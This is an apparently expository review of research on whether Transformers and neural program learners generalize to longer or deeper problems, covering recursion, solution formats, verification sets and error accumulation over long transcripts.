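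Looping can still help on other tasks. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that ordinary Transformers with up to 24 layers failed on questions that chain together more facts than the training questions did, and that, unlike the looped models, they could not adjust the amount of computation to the question.

### Depth, length and number of layers

Deeper expressions are usually longer too. In Ito and colleagues' arithmetic tests, the average length rose from about 10 symbols at depth 2 to about 17 at depth 3, so either the added depth or the added length could explain the failures.

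*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) varied nesting depth and length separately. A GPT-2 model learned to evaluate Boolean expressions with at most five operations without writing out intermediate steps. On expressions with six operations, its accuracy was 86% at depth 4, 82% at depth 5 and 64% at depth 6. Across the whole test, accuracy had an average correlation of −0.92 with depth and −0.21 with length.

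Those figures exaggerate the contrast, because each correlation with depth is based on only three or four points. Length also affected accuracy just beyond the training range. At depth 4, accuracy fell from 100% with five operations to 70% with seven, then changed little with additional operations.

The paper argues that each layer can resolve only one level of nesting, so the number of layers limits how deeply nested an expression the model can solve. In its examples, the right answer appears in later layers for deeper expressions. But models with four and eight layers differed by at most one percentage point at every depth up to 10. If the number of layers set the limit, the eight-layer model should have solved much deeper expressions.

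The depth of the training examples is a better explanation. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment on plans with exactly 48 subgoals, nested to different depths. In models with 2 to 12 layers, the depth that a model could resolve in one call depended on the training depth, not the number of layers. Models could still solve deeper plans when these were split into several calls, each within the training depths. Plans too deep for one call needed about 21 calls on average after training at depth 2, but fewer than 5 after training at depth 8.

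Training on deeper examples also raises the limit, but it can weaken other abilities. A small Transformer in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) handled nesting depths 0 and 1 but failed at depth 2 and beyond. With deeper examples in its training data, it reached depth 7 but could no longer handle longer inputs. A very different kind of network showed the same trade-off, which the paper therefore attributes to the training procedure.

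### A network that counts brackets

Ito and colleagues also built a looped Transformer that finds the innermost expressions by counting brackets. The count goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket, and the highest count marks the deepest brackets. In ((1 or 0) and (not 0)), the network finds "1 or 0" and "not 0" and evaluates both in the same pass.

Within each marked group, attention gathers the values at the position of the operation. A small network then looks up the result. For Boolean logic, the lookup needs only eight cases if the order of the values doesn't matter. The result replaces the operation, the rest of the group becomes blank, and a gate copies everything outside the group unchanged. The first pass leaves (1 and 1), the second leaves 1, and the network stops because no brackets remain.

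The researchers first set the weights by hand and proved that the Boolean version is correct at any depth. They then trained the same design from random weights on depths 1 and 2. All ten arithmetic runs succeeded, as did nine of the ten runs on each of the other tasks. The trained networks solved all 100 test problems at each depth from 3 to 30. The longest problem had more than 41,000 tokens, and the Boolean network had only 280 trainable parameters.

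The network had to learn which symbols raise or lower the count, which symbols to combine, and the lookup table. The designers supplied the rest: the running count, the choice of its highest value, the walls between groups, the copying gate, the stopping rule, and a constraint that forced the network to represent whole symbols after each pass.

The lookup therefore receives only one operation and its values at a time, however deep the expression is. This removes the shift in the rule's input, but it relies on brackets that show the structure explicitly. The network also adds up the contents of a group regardless of order, so it couldn't distinguish 5 − 3 from 3 − 5.

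### Shortcuts in place of recursion

A recursive rule solves a problem by applying itself to a smaller part of the same problem. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, studied a simple example, adding one to a binary number. If the last bit is 0, it becomes 1. If the last bit is 1, it becomes 0 and the rule applies again to the bits before it. If only a 1 is left, it becomes 10. The recursion is as deep as the run of ones at the end of the number.

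The researchers trained small Transformers to write the whole answer at once, highest bit first. By altering half-written answers and the position signals, they worked out that the models had learned to copy everything before the last 0, write a 1, and fill the remaining places with zeros. This correctly turns 1011 into 1100, but it can't work for a number such as 111, which has no zeros. The models failed on every such number, usually by writing one zero too few.

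Only 17 of the 131,072 numbers in the largest training set consist entirely of ones. Adding extra copies of these rare cases to the training data helped considerably and barely affected other numbers. But Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody could have identified these cases beforehand without understanding the procedure the model had learned.

The results were much better when models learned one step of the recursion at a time. Each step replaces a short piece of text and copies the rest, using a rule with only three cases. With the highest bit first, one- and two-layer models were more than 99% accurate on inputs up to 20 symbols longer than any in training. Here a model could have solved hard problems by repeating the step, although it had failed to learn a reliable way to do the whole recursion at once.

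The models did worse on branching trees. They could list a tree's values in one particular order by copying them as they appeared and ignoring the brackets, and this worked on new trees. They failed completely on an order that had no such shortcut, even though the test trees had the same depths as the training trees. Models that learned to perform a fixed number of steps did so by removing a fixed number of brackets, with different parts of their attention handling different depths. A deeper tree would need parts that had not developed during training.

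### Folding a sheet of paper

Gokul and Meher (2026), in *ORION*, tested a task whose state consists of stacks. A program folds a square sheet several times, each time turning part of the sheet over onto another part, so layers pile up. It then punches a hole through the folded sheet, and the model has to name every original cell the hole passes through.

The models trained on one to four folds of sheets with 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 cells and gave only the final answer. During training, ORION adds extra outputs that must give the exact state after each fold, which encourages the network to represent that state internally. The table shows how this supervision and the position encoding affected the percentage of correct answers.

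| Position encoding | Exact states in training | 5–8 folds | 8 × 8 sheets | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No | 2.1 | 17.1 | 0.4 |
| Absolute | Yes | 2.6 | 17.1 | 0.4 |
| Rotary | No | 65.1 | 19.1 | 1.8 |
| Rotary | Yes | 66.7 | 19.6 | 2.2 |

Rotary encoding alone accounts for nearly all of the 66.7% that the paper's abstract attributes to ORION. More folds make a longer program, which creates the same position problem as three-digit sums.

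Exact states added only 1.6 points. The benefit was larger in a model with 26 million parameters, where accuracy rose from 54.6% to 62.8%, with gains in all five training runs. Two smaller models gained almost nothing.

Accuracy also falls steeply as the number of folds increases, which the averages don't show. In a separate, shorter experiment, the model with both rotary encoding and exact states scored 85% on five folds, 63% on six, 22% on seven and 7% on eight. Exact states helped slightly up to seven folds but not at eight.

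Taller stacks may not be the main reason for this decline. Gokul and Meher also tested GridShift, in which a program slides the rows and columns of a grid without stacking anything. With rotary encoding, accuracy on unseen numbers of shifts was 57.5%, or 59.8% with exact states. Both figures are slightly lower than those for folding. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tasks differ in other ways and the paper doesn't break down the folding results by stack height.

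No version could handle larger sheets. One likely reason is that the token for size 8 never appeared in training.

Gokul and Meher also argue that the states must be in an exact, standard form, because training with random, shuffled or scrambled states didn't work. But all of those tests used absolute positions, and ORION itself scored only 2.6% with them. The tests therefore can't show that the exact form matters when the model has a suitable position encoding.

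### Erasing finished work

Writing out every step keeps the state in the text but also fills it with finished work. At the last step of the opening example, a normal chain-of-thought still contains 1 + 5 and 4 × 6, although only 2 × 7 matters. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) lets the model mark finished work so that a simple program can erase it.

The model writes one marker when it starts a piece of work, a second before the result, and a third after the result. When the third marker appears, the program deletes the work and all three markers, leaving only the result. One piece of work can contain another, just as one function in a computer program can call another.

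The amount of text then depends on how much the model has to store at once, not on how many steps it has taken. Yang and colleagues used logic problems in which a solver tries each variable as true and then as false. The number of combinations doubles with every variable, but the solver only has to store its current choices and the results it still needs. For one type of problem with ten variables, the longest text fell from 151,661 tokens to 649, and for another it fell from 13,804 to 2,507.

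Erasing doesn't reduce the number of steps, and it can't remove unfinished work. In the expression at the start of this section, all three waiting operations have to stay in the text until 1 + 5 is calculated. A long calculation with a short stack can therefore resemble the training examples at every step, while a more deeply nested one still produces longer inputs. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines the same erasing rule with a separate memory outside the text.

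### Running programs one small change at a time

*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses PENCIL to train a 59.5-million-parameter Transformer to run programs in MicroPy, a small language that can express any computation. At each step, the model reads the program's definitions, the current values and the stack of unfinished work. It then writes a single change, either looking something up or simplifying an expression.

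Suppose a program calls foo(bar(obj1)), where both functions return whatever they receive. The model keeps foo on the stack while it works on bar. It looks up the definition of bar, records that bar's parameter x stands for obj1, and then looks up x. The result, obj1, replaces all the work on bar, and the model can start on foo. The model predicts each of these changes separately.

There are only finitely many kinds of change, but the stack around them can take many forms, and random programs rarely produce some of them. Xu and colleagues therefore built a plan sampler, which starts from the stack they want and works backwards:

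1. It chooses a lookup for the model to perform, then adds layers of unfinished work around it, up to a set depth.
2. It writes an expression that will produce this stack when it runs.
3. It runs the expression with an ordinary interpreter and finds the step with the planned stack.
4. It keeps that step as a training example and discards the others.

The sampler sometimes also places the expression inside a larger random program, so that the surrounding text varies. The rest of the training data comes from ordinary random programs. The method is like choosing the length of a carry before filling in the digits, except that it produces training data as well as tests. The interpreter supplies the right answer for every example.

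No training program took more than 128 lines to run. The test used 252 human-written programs that copied and flipped bits, added and multiplied binary numbers, and solved or checked small logic problems. The longest took 7,552 lines, 59 times the training limit. The model got every token right in all 224,708 steps.

By the first-mistake argument, it would run each of these programs correctly from start to finish. But if the steps were independent, even a perfect score on 224,708 of them would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 1 in 75,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a program of 7,552 steps would fail about 10% of the time. The real steps aren't independent, and the result comes from one training run.

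### Longer runs without clearly taller stacks

Xu and colleagues note that the extra length is in the whole run, not in what the model reads at each step. The longest input to any test step was 2,197 tokens, well within the 4,096-token window used in training.

They don't compare the heights of the training and test stacks or give the plan sampler's depth limit, but the test programs provide some evidence about stack height. The programs that copy, flip and add bits finish each round by calling themselves, and MicroPy replaces the finished call with the new one instead of stacking it on top. Multiplication moves from one bit to the next in the same way. So although ten-bit numbers take many more steps than two-bit numbers, they shouldn't need a much taller stack.

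The logic solver, by contrast, has to be able to undo each choice, so an earlier choice stays on the stack while the solver tries the next variable. The test problems had at most four variables, which limits how tall the stack can grow this way. One training example in the paper already has about a dozen layers of unfinished work. Some solver stacks could have been taller than any in training, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

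The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can repeat familiar kinds of steps for a very long time, but only weak evidence about taller stacks. A researcher could test taller stacks directly by training a model with plans of up to ten layers, then giving it correct twenty-layer stacks and measuring its accuracy on single steps.

Xu and colleagues show what happened when they left certain kinds of steps out of the training data. One model had to copy a list of 52 updates in a single step, more than it had ever written in training. It replaced one object's name with another in the 18th update and copied the rest correctly. Another model had never seen a function call without arguments. It wrote seven wrong tokens in a run of 3,544 lines. At least 99.8% of the lines were right, but the program failed.

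The main model had trained on both kinds of step and made neither mistake. The researchers knew to include those steps because they had designed the language and could anticipate where it would cause trouble. The plan sampler can produce a correct example of a rare stack without running a long program, but only if someone has thought of that stack or set the sampler's limits high enough to reach it.

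## Solution formats whose step inputs can all be listed

Some designs restrict what a model reads at each step so tightly that a developer can list every possible step input and test the model on each one. A model that passes will solve problems of any size. The 200 cases of column addition weren't a complete list of step inputs, because the models also read positions and earlier working. The designs below remove that extra material or give it a fixed form.

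### Programs that call other programs

*Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) introduced a network that runs small programs, which can call other programs. Its core is an LSTM, which updates a list of numbers called the hidden state at each step. The core takes as input the current program, its arguments and a small view of the problem. It outputs the next program to call, the arguments for that program, and the probability that the current program has finished.

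An addition problem is laid out as a grid with four rows: the two numbers, the carries and the answer. Each row has a pointer, and the network reads only the four cells under the pointers. The program ADD calls ADD1, which adds the current column, and then LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one column to the left. To find 96 + 125, ADD makes this pair of calls three times.

When one program calls another, the system stores the caller's hidden state on a stack and starts the new program with a hidden state of zero. ADD1 therefore starts from the same hidden state in the first column as in the hundredth. The training data includes every call in the right order, so it contains much more information than the answers alone.

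### How a loop makes length matter

ADD repeats the same two calls in a loop without resetting its hidden state, so by the hundredth column that state has been updated about 200 times. A network trained on three-digit sums was never trained on states with so many updates. The digits under the pointers did appear in training, but the network's next step also depends on the hidden state, and longer numbers can always produce new hidden states.

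Bubble sort sweeps through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Reed and de Freitas trained their network to do this on lists of up to 20 numbers, and it could sort much longer ones. But at a length of about 60, its sweeps began to take the wrong number of steps.

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, replaced the loops with recursion. ADD calls ADD1, then LSHIFT, then ADD again. Each new ADD starts with a hidden state of zero, so that state doesn't depend on the columns already added. Each ADD makes at most three calls, however long the numbers are. They changed only the training examples and kept the network's design the same.

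The table compares the two versions on three tasks. Quicksort picks one value, moves smaller values to its left, and sorts the two sides separately. Topological sort orders the points of a graph so that every arrow points forward. Each score is the percentage of 30 random problems solved.

| Task | Size in training | Size in test | Loop | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | Up to 2 | 3 | 6.7 | 100 |
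| Bubble sort | Up to 2 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Quicksort | 5 | 11 | 73.3 | 100 |
| Quicksort | 5 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Quicksort | 5 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Topological sort | 5 (one graph) | 8 | 0 | 100 |
| Topological sort | 5 (one graph) | 70 | 0 | 100 |

The bubble sort comparison puts the loop version at a disadvantage because a sweep through two numbers needs only one comparison, so the training examples never show a sweep that continues. The recursive examples do, because the program calls itself after the first comparison and then stops at the end of the list. In a fairer test, Cai and colleagues trained a variant on lists of six and seven numbers. The loop version still fell from 86.7% at length 7 to 6.7% at length 8, while the recursive version stayed at 100%.

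Bubble sort contains several loops, and replacing only the outermost one barely helped. That version scored 23% on lists of three numbers and 0% on lists of eight.

Loops don't always fail. On addition, the recursive and loop versions were both right at every length tested, up to 5,000 digits. They differed only when the training data was cut to five single-digit sums. The recursive version could then solve any long sum made from those five, such as 822 + 233 if 8 + 2 and 2 + 3 were among them, but the loop version could not.

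### Flags in place of names and values

Recursion removes the effect of a long history, but a step input can also contain a number larger than any in the training data. For example, a network trained on graphs with points numbered up to seven has never received the number 70. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem by not giving the network the points' numbers. For topological sort, the network receives the colour of one point, the colour of another point's next neighbour, and a flag for whether the stack is empty. A colour marks a point as not yet reached, in progress or finished, and a fourth value means that there is no such point. This gives at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, most of which never occur.

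In quicksort, the network reads four yes-or-no flags, which indicate whether the current value is less than or equal to the value chosen for comparison, whether a pointer has reached its target, whether a section still needs sorting, and whether the stack is empty. The network never reads the values or the length of the list.

These flags explain much of the success. Ordinary code compares the values, stores the point numbers and moves the pointers, so the network only has to choose the next operation. The results therefore show that a network can learn to control an algorithm from a few short examples, but not that it can learn to compare numbers larger than those it has seen.

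### Checking every case once

Cai and colleagues tested every case to prove that the recursive programs always work. The scores above can't establish this, because thirty correct answers out of thirty are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%.

The trained network passes if it gives the same next output as a correct reference program for every sequence of step inputs that can occur within one call of a program. By the first-mistake argument, a network that passes can't make a mistake on any valid problem.

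V is infinite for a loop because every extra column creates a longer sequence. Recursion caps each call at a small number of steps, so V is finite as long as the network has only finitely many possible inputs at each step.

To build V, a developer starts with everything the network could read when the main program begins, then follows P to find what the network could read after each operation, repeating this until nothing new appears. Any case missing from V would go untested and could come up in a real problem, while extra cases never occur and may have no right answer.

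The developer then picks ordinary problems that together produce every sequence in V. Cai and colleagues call these problems the verification set. For addition, it contains 20,181 sums, assuming that both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros. This figure matches a count of neighbouring columns, because each call to ADD reads one column and then moves to the next:

| Situation | Count |
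|---|---|
| A column with another to its left | 100 digit pairs × 2 carries × 100 digit pairs in the next column = 20,000 |
| The last column, with no incoming carry | 100 |
| The last column, with an incoming carry | 9 × 9 = 81 |
| Total | 20,181 |

Sums of at most four digits can produce all of these cases. Two digits form the neighbouring columns, a third may be needed on the right to produce a carry, and a fourth on the left if the next column contains a zero. A developer can therefore verify that the network adds million-digit numbers correctly by testing it on four-digit ones. The verification sets for the other tasks are even smaller, with 73 graphs for topological sort and one list of ten numbers for quicksort.

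The addition network had trained on only 200 sums of up to three digits. These include at most 600 pairs of neighbouring columns, or about 3% of the cases in the table, yet the network passed the whole verification set. Training therefore doesn't need to cover every case if a developer can check them all afterwards. The shift term in Corollary 4 also no longer matters, because a model that is correct on every step input remains correct however often each input occurs.

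Checking is much harder without such a list. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) uses a logic solver to check programs learned by Transformers. For one counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes to check all inputs with a total length of seven, and had not finished those of length eight after eight hours. The researchers instead ran the program on every input of length eight, but this does not show whether the program is correct for length nine.

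The method also works only when perception is simple. If the digits were handwritten, two images of a 7 would almost never be identical, so no list could include every image. Cai and colleagues say their procedure doesn't work for images or speech.

### When the same context has two right answers

A language model reads running text instead of four cells under pointers. Xiao and Liu (2025) ask in *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths* what format a written solution must have for a similar guarantee to hold.

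Short examples can't determine the answers to longer problems (Theorem 3.1). If a function gives the correct output for every text of up to N symbols, infinitely many other functions agree with it on all those texts and differ on longer ones. Adding a small term to the function that depends only on symbol N + 1, and equals zero when that place is empty, produces one of them. The term has no effect on short texts, so no amount of short training data can reveal whether it is there.

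Xiao and Liu conclude that better position encodings can't guarantee length generalization. They are right, but an encoding can still make a model much more likely to learn the right function, as position coupling did for addition.

Their own condition, (n, r)-consistency, requires that each symbol of a step's output be determined by at most n snippets of the input, each r symbols long, with one centred on the same position as the output symbol. If the same snippets appear in another step's input, whatever its length and however far apart the snippets are, the output symbol at the matching position must be the same.

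Addition on a single line fails this test. After the ones column of 123 + 567, the model has written a 0 and a mark for a carry of 1. The relevant snippets are "123", "567", and the carry mark with its neighbours, and the next digit is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. But 12342 + 45678 contains the same three snippets after its own ones column, and its next digit is 2, because 4 + 7 + 1 = 12.

| | 123 + 567 | 12342 + 45678 |
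|---|---|---|
| Snippets present | 123, 567, carry mark and 0 | 123, 567, carry mark and 0 |
| Digits to add next | 2 and 6 | 4 and 7 |
| Total with the carry | 9 | 12 |
| Digit to write | 9 | 2 |

A model that relies on these snippets will get one of the sums wrong. Longer snippets don't solve the problem, because even longer numbers can contain those too.

Xiao and Liu add a second line with three markers. I and J are below the two digits to add, and K marks where to write the result. In the short sum, I is below the 2 in "123". In the long sum, it is below the 4, so the marked snippet "123" no longer appears there and the conflict disappears. The markers move one column left after each step. This format is (3, 3)-consistent.

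One of the multiplication formats fails for a different reason. It expands 1 × 3 into 1 + 1 + 1 by writing one copy of the 1 at a time, so the model has to stop after the right number of copies. When the multiplier is large, no fixed number of snippets can include all the copies, so the model lacks the information it needs to stop correctly. The format that works has 11 lines, with markers for the current digits, the ends of the numbers and the place to write.

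### Consistent formats in practice

Xiao and Liu trained small Transformers on single steps from short problems and then tested them on longer ones. Both single-line formats failed on the longer problems. The table shows the formats whose step inputs can all be listed. Arithmetic here means evaluating expressions with brackets modulo 7.

| Task | Longest in training | Accuracy at moderate lengths | Accuracy at the greatest length tested |
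|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 19 symbols | 100% up to 99 symbols | 91.8% up to 999 |
| Parity | 7 bits | 100% up to 99 bits | 100% up to 999 |
| Addition | 7 digits | 100% up to 30 digits | 77.5% up to 50 |
| Multiplication | 5 digits | 100% up to 10 digits | 61.4% up to 25 |
| Division | 5 digits | 99.6% to 100% up to 10 digits | 65.7% up to 25 |

The test problems in every task except arithmetic had random lengths up to the limit, so the averages include many short problems. Accuracy on 50-digit sums must therefore be well below 77.5%.

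The decline is consistent with the theory. Xiao and Liu prove that, for any (n, r)-consistent format, some Transformer with n layers performs every step correctly at any length, but they don't prove that training will produce it. In a trained model, longer texts dilute the attention on the marked digits, even though the marked snippets are still familiar.

A finite list of snippets can also be too long for training to cover. In the arithmetic task, 17 neighbouring symbols determine the one in the middle. Stretches of nine digits joined by plus, minus or times signs alone give 7⁹ × 3⁸, or about 265 billion, possibilities. The training data had 12.8 million steps of at most 19 symbols, so it contained no more than 243 million snippets. The format alone therefore cannot explain the model's perfect score on expressions of up to 99 symbols, and the network must also have generalised from a small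 sample. Cai and colleagues checked the remaining cases for addition, but nobody did so for this task.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a model to generalize, and Xiao and Liu don't claim that every reasoning problem has a format that satisfies it.

### Copying the whole state at every step

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. It can run any algorithm, and each step changes the tape only near the head. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses this step-by-step editing as a general pattern for chains of thought. In a Turing Program, every line is a copy of the line before it with a small change.

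Here is their format for 4,324 + 139. The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 in the column being added, and the brackets hold the carry and the answer so far.

| Line | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 432e+13j (1, 3) | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| 43c+1d (0, 63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| 4d+b (0, 463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^ (0, 4463) | 4, with no second digit |
| 4463 | Final answer |

The current digits are always at the ends of the two numbers, and each line drops the digits used in the line before. The calculation has very few cases. But the model also has to copy everything else, and copying becomes unfamiliar when the numbers are longer. The symbol to copy is about 100 tokens back with 50-digit numbers but about 200 tokens back with 100-digit numbers, which is further than in any training example.

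Hou and colleagues handle this with a position method called Hard-ALiBi. Attention in a Transformer is split into parallel parts called heads, and their addition model has 16 per layer. Six can attend only to the last few tokens, while the other ten can attend to everything but receive no information about position. This lets the model copy by matching the last few symbols it wrote to the same symbols in the previous line, then copying whatever comes next, regardless of the distance between the two lines.

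The model also reads only the most recent 500 tokens, roughly the length of its training texts. For 100-digit numbers, this window is long enough to hold the line being copied, and it keeps older lines from accumulating in the input.

Matching can go wrong if the same symbols appear in two places. In a number such as 7,777,777,777, the last few digits don't show how far the copying has got. The paper's theorem therefore assumes that no run of n symbols appears twice in the input and that the machine never creates such a repeat. If these conditions hold and the head stays within the space of the input, a program of a kind Transformers can carry out simulates the machine correctly for a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Long repeats are rare in the random numbers that Hou and colleagues used, so their tests give little evidence about numbers with many repeated digits.

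The models trained on numbers of up to 50 digits. At 100 digits, they solved 98% of additions and about 97% of multiplications by a one-digit or three-digit number. Solving one 100-digit sum takes roughly 15,000 tokens, so if errors are independent, 98% accuracy means only about one error in 750,000 tokens. It also shows how expensive the format is, since nearly all of those tokens are copies. (The MicroPy model avoids this expense by writing only the change and leaving an ordinary program to apply it.)

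Hou and colleagues also trained models on ten randomly generated Turing machines. The models predicted the next tape almost perfectly for tapes two to three times longer than those in training, but this test covered only single steps. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy sometimes falls at lengths just beyond those in training.

In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained language model, on 18 tasks. In their format, the model begins each step by writing out the values it needs, rather than the whole state, so that the calculation can use nearby text. After fine-tuning on short additions, the model solved 97.0% of short ones, 92.5% of medium ones and 86.5% of long ones. With digit labels in place of this format, it solved 57.0%, 34.5% and 24.0%.

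Writing out the values first helped some tasks far more than others. Without it, accuracy on long problems fell from 92.6% to 63.6% on an enumeration task, but only from 90.0% to 88.0% on a simulation task. The format makes the calculation familiar, but the model must first find the right values in a growing text, and the format doesn't make that step familiar.

### Where the format comes from

All these formats require someone who knows the algorithm. Cai and colleagues needed a correct program both to produce the training examples and to construct V. A developer with such a program could run it on the hard problems directly, so the network isn't practically useful for addition or sorting.

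Small choices in the algorithm also affect how hard the cases are to list. An earlier version of their quicksort generalized just as well in tests, but it had no operation for moving one pointer directly to another. It therefore needed more programs and more observations, which made the list of cases so hard to work out that they changed the algorithm.

Xiao and Liu outline a way to create markers automatically. The procedure looks for a context with two possible outputs, adds markers that tell them apart, and repeats until no conflicts remain. But it gives every context its own markers and takes far too much computation to be practical. It also requires the correct outputs to find the conflicts.

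Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, get similar results from less detailed examples. Their network moves around a grid, reading one cell at a time. It learns from an expert's visible actions, which are the symbol read, the symbol written and the direction of each move. The examples don't divide the work into subprograms or show the expert's internal states.

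After training on 250 examples of decimal addition with at most three digits, their networks passed every test up to 5,000 digits, the longest length tested. The tests included numbers made of one repeated digit, which can expose failures on long carries. The researchers then extracted a finite table of states and actions from the trained networks and proved that the table adds correctly at any length. Cai and colleagues made the number of cases finite by resetting the hidden state, whereas here the extraction reduces the hidden state to a finite set. The proof covers only the extracted table, and extending it to the network itself requires further assumptions, which the researchers support with experiments.

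Papazov and colleagues also trained a network to act as a universal machine, which reads a description of any Turing machine and simulates that machine. The network learned from 75 examples of five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols. It then worked on inputs of up to 500 symbols, the longest tested, including on five programs not in its training data. Such a network can run new algorithms without further training, but someone still has to write them.

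## Long transcripts: familiar steps in unfamiliar surroundings

In an ordinary conversation or chain-of-thought, a model's earlier work stays in the text. At the hundredth step, the model reads the ninety-nine steps before it. The state may be as simple as it was at the start, but the text around it is much longer. It's hard to know whether large pretrained models saw similar text this long in training, because developers rarely publish the training data.

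### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total that started at zero. The prompt supplied both the facts and the plan, so the test measured only whether a model could carry the plan out. The models had to answer without writing any working.

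All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Single-turn accuracy, scored against the model's own previous total, also fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, they compared the healed histories described in the first section with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when the history was fully correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which they attribute to the length of the text. The decline was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed almost perfectly accurate.

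### The total grows too

Both the length of the text and the arithmetic change between turn 1 and turn 100. At the first turn the total is zero, so the model only has to look up a number and copy it. Later turns require addition, and the totals tend to get larger.

A random whole number from −99 to 99 has a typical size (root mean square) of about 57. If every turn added a fresh random number, the total after t turns would have a typical size of about 57√t, or 570 after 100 turns. In this experiment it grows faster, because each run draws its 100 numbers once and reuses them. If those numbers average a little above zero, the total drifts upwards. This drift raises the typical size after 100 turns to about 810.

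Large language models have seen three-digit numbers in training, so this growth may not take the state outside the training range. But it can make the additions harder, which could explain some of the decline on correct histories.

Several of the paper's additional experiments bear on this question, but none of them settles it:

- **Addition alone:** Models that added two unrelated numbers at each turn stayed almost perfect over long runs. A long transcript therefore doesn't spoil addition in general. The paper doesn't give the size of these numbers.
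- **No dictionary:** Models that received each number directly and added it to a running total did better than on the full task, but their accuracy still declined slowly. The total grew here too.
- **A shorter history:** Gemma 3 12B lasted much longer when it could read only the most recent turns. The total grew as before, so the surrounding text clearly matters. But a shorter history also contains fewer of the model's own mistakes.

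A better control would keep only the last two digits of the total. The state would then stay between 0 and 99 no matter how long the run lasted, and any decline in accuracy on a correct history would have to come from the text.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The evidence for self-conditioning is stronger, because it comes from comparing the same turn under different histories. At turn 100, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The text was the same length in each case, and the totals were probably of similar size. Larger models were no more resistant to this effect, even those that were almost perfect when the history was correct.

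Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training, which rewards a language model for predicting how a text is likely to continue. A text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another. The same tendency helps when the prompt contains good worked examples.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a related effect on multiple-choice science questions. Models often repeated wrong answers that the researchers had planted earlier in the conversation, and the effect grew with the number of mistaken turns. The researchers picked the planted answers at random, so they weren't just mistakes the models were already inclined to make.

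Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before each answer, behaved differently on the running sum. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all of them were right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the same way. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so earlier work has less influence on new answers.

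The researchers noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. A model that doesn't use its last total presumably has to add up all the numbers again. If so, thinking avoids the bad answers by replacing a short step with a much longer calculation.

Ordinary chain-of-thought didn't remove self-conditioning in the Gemma 3 models. Asking models to check their previous total had mixed results, because the checks took up space and contained errors of their own.

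### Longer tasks and newer models

Thinking also helped when a model received many words in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that had to answer without written reasoning reached at most six.

Much newer models still lose accuracy on longer tasks, although these tasks are far harder than a sum. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for working 3D scenes. GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on scenes with 13 stages as on short ones. Its score fell least when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each stage of a scene is different and has to fit the earlier ones, so this decline doesn't show how well the model would apply a simple rule repeatedly.

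Many failures in long sessions come from inherited mistakes. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) sorted the errors that models made in long data-analysis sessions. Three kinds together made up 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's: forgetting earlier information, choosing the wrong version of the data, and working correctly from a wrong earlier result. The last kind was the most common of the three. Like the propagation errors in multiplication, these errors aren't evidence of a shift in step inputs.

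### A counter that fails when other text comes between

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested about the simplest possible state, a running count. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag the code if it had appeared before. It never got the count wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps.

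Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count went wrong in all 20 runs, and a repeat on a second machine gave the same result. The added text made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100. Runs without this text reached far longer prompts by step 400 with no counting errors, so total length can't explain the failure.

The irrelevant text had no clear effect on the additions. Their error rate, which includes mistakes in copying the code, was 0.77% without the block and 0.58% with it. Each addition uses two numbers from the current record, whereas the count depends on the model's previous answer, which now came before the block. The rule for the count was still "add one", and the model had been applying it correctly to the same numbers. This is nearly a pure case of a familiar state in disruptive surroundings, although nobody outside the developer can check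 how often similar text appeared in Qwen3's training data.

In another experiment, Serval added 10 to one of the model's counts. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number without correcting it. When each later record came with a reminder of the true count, all 20 returned to it within two steps.

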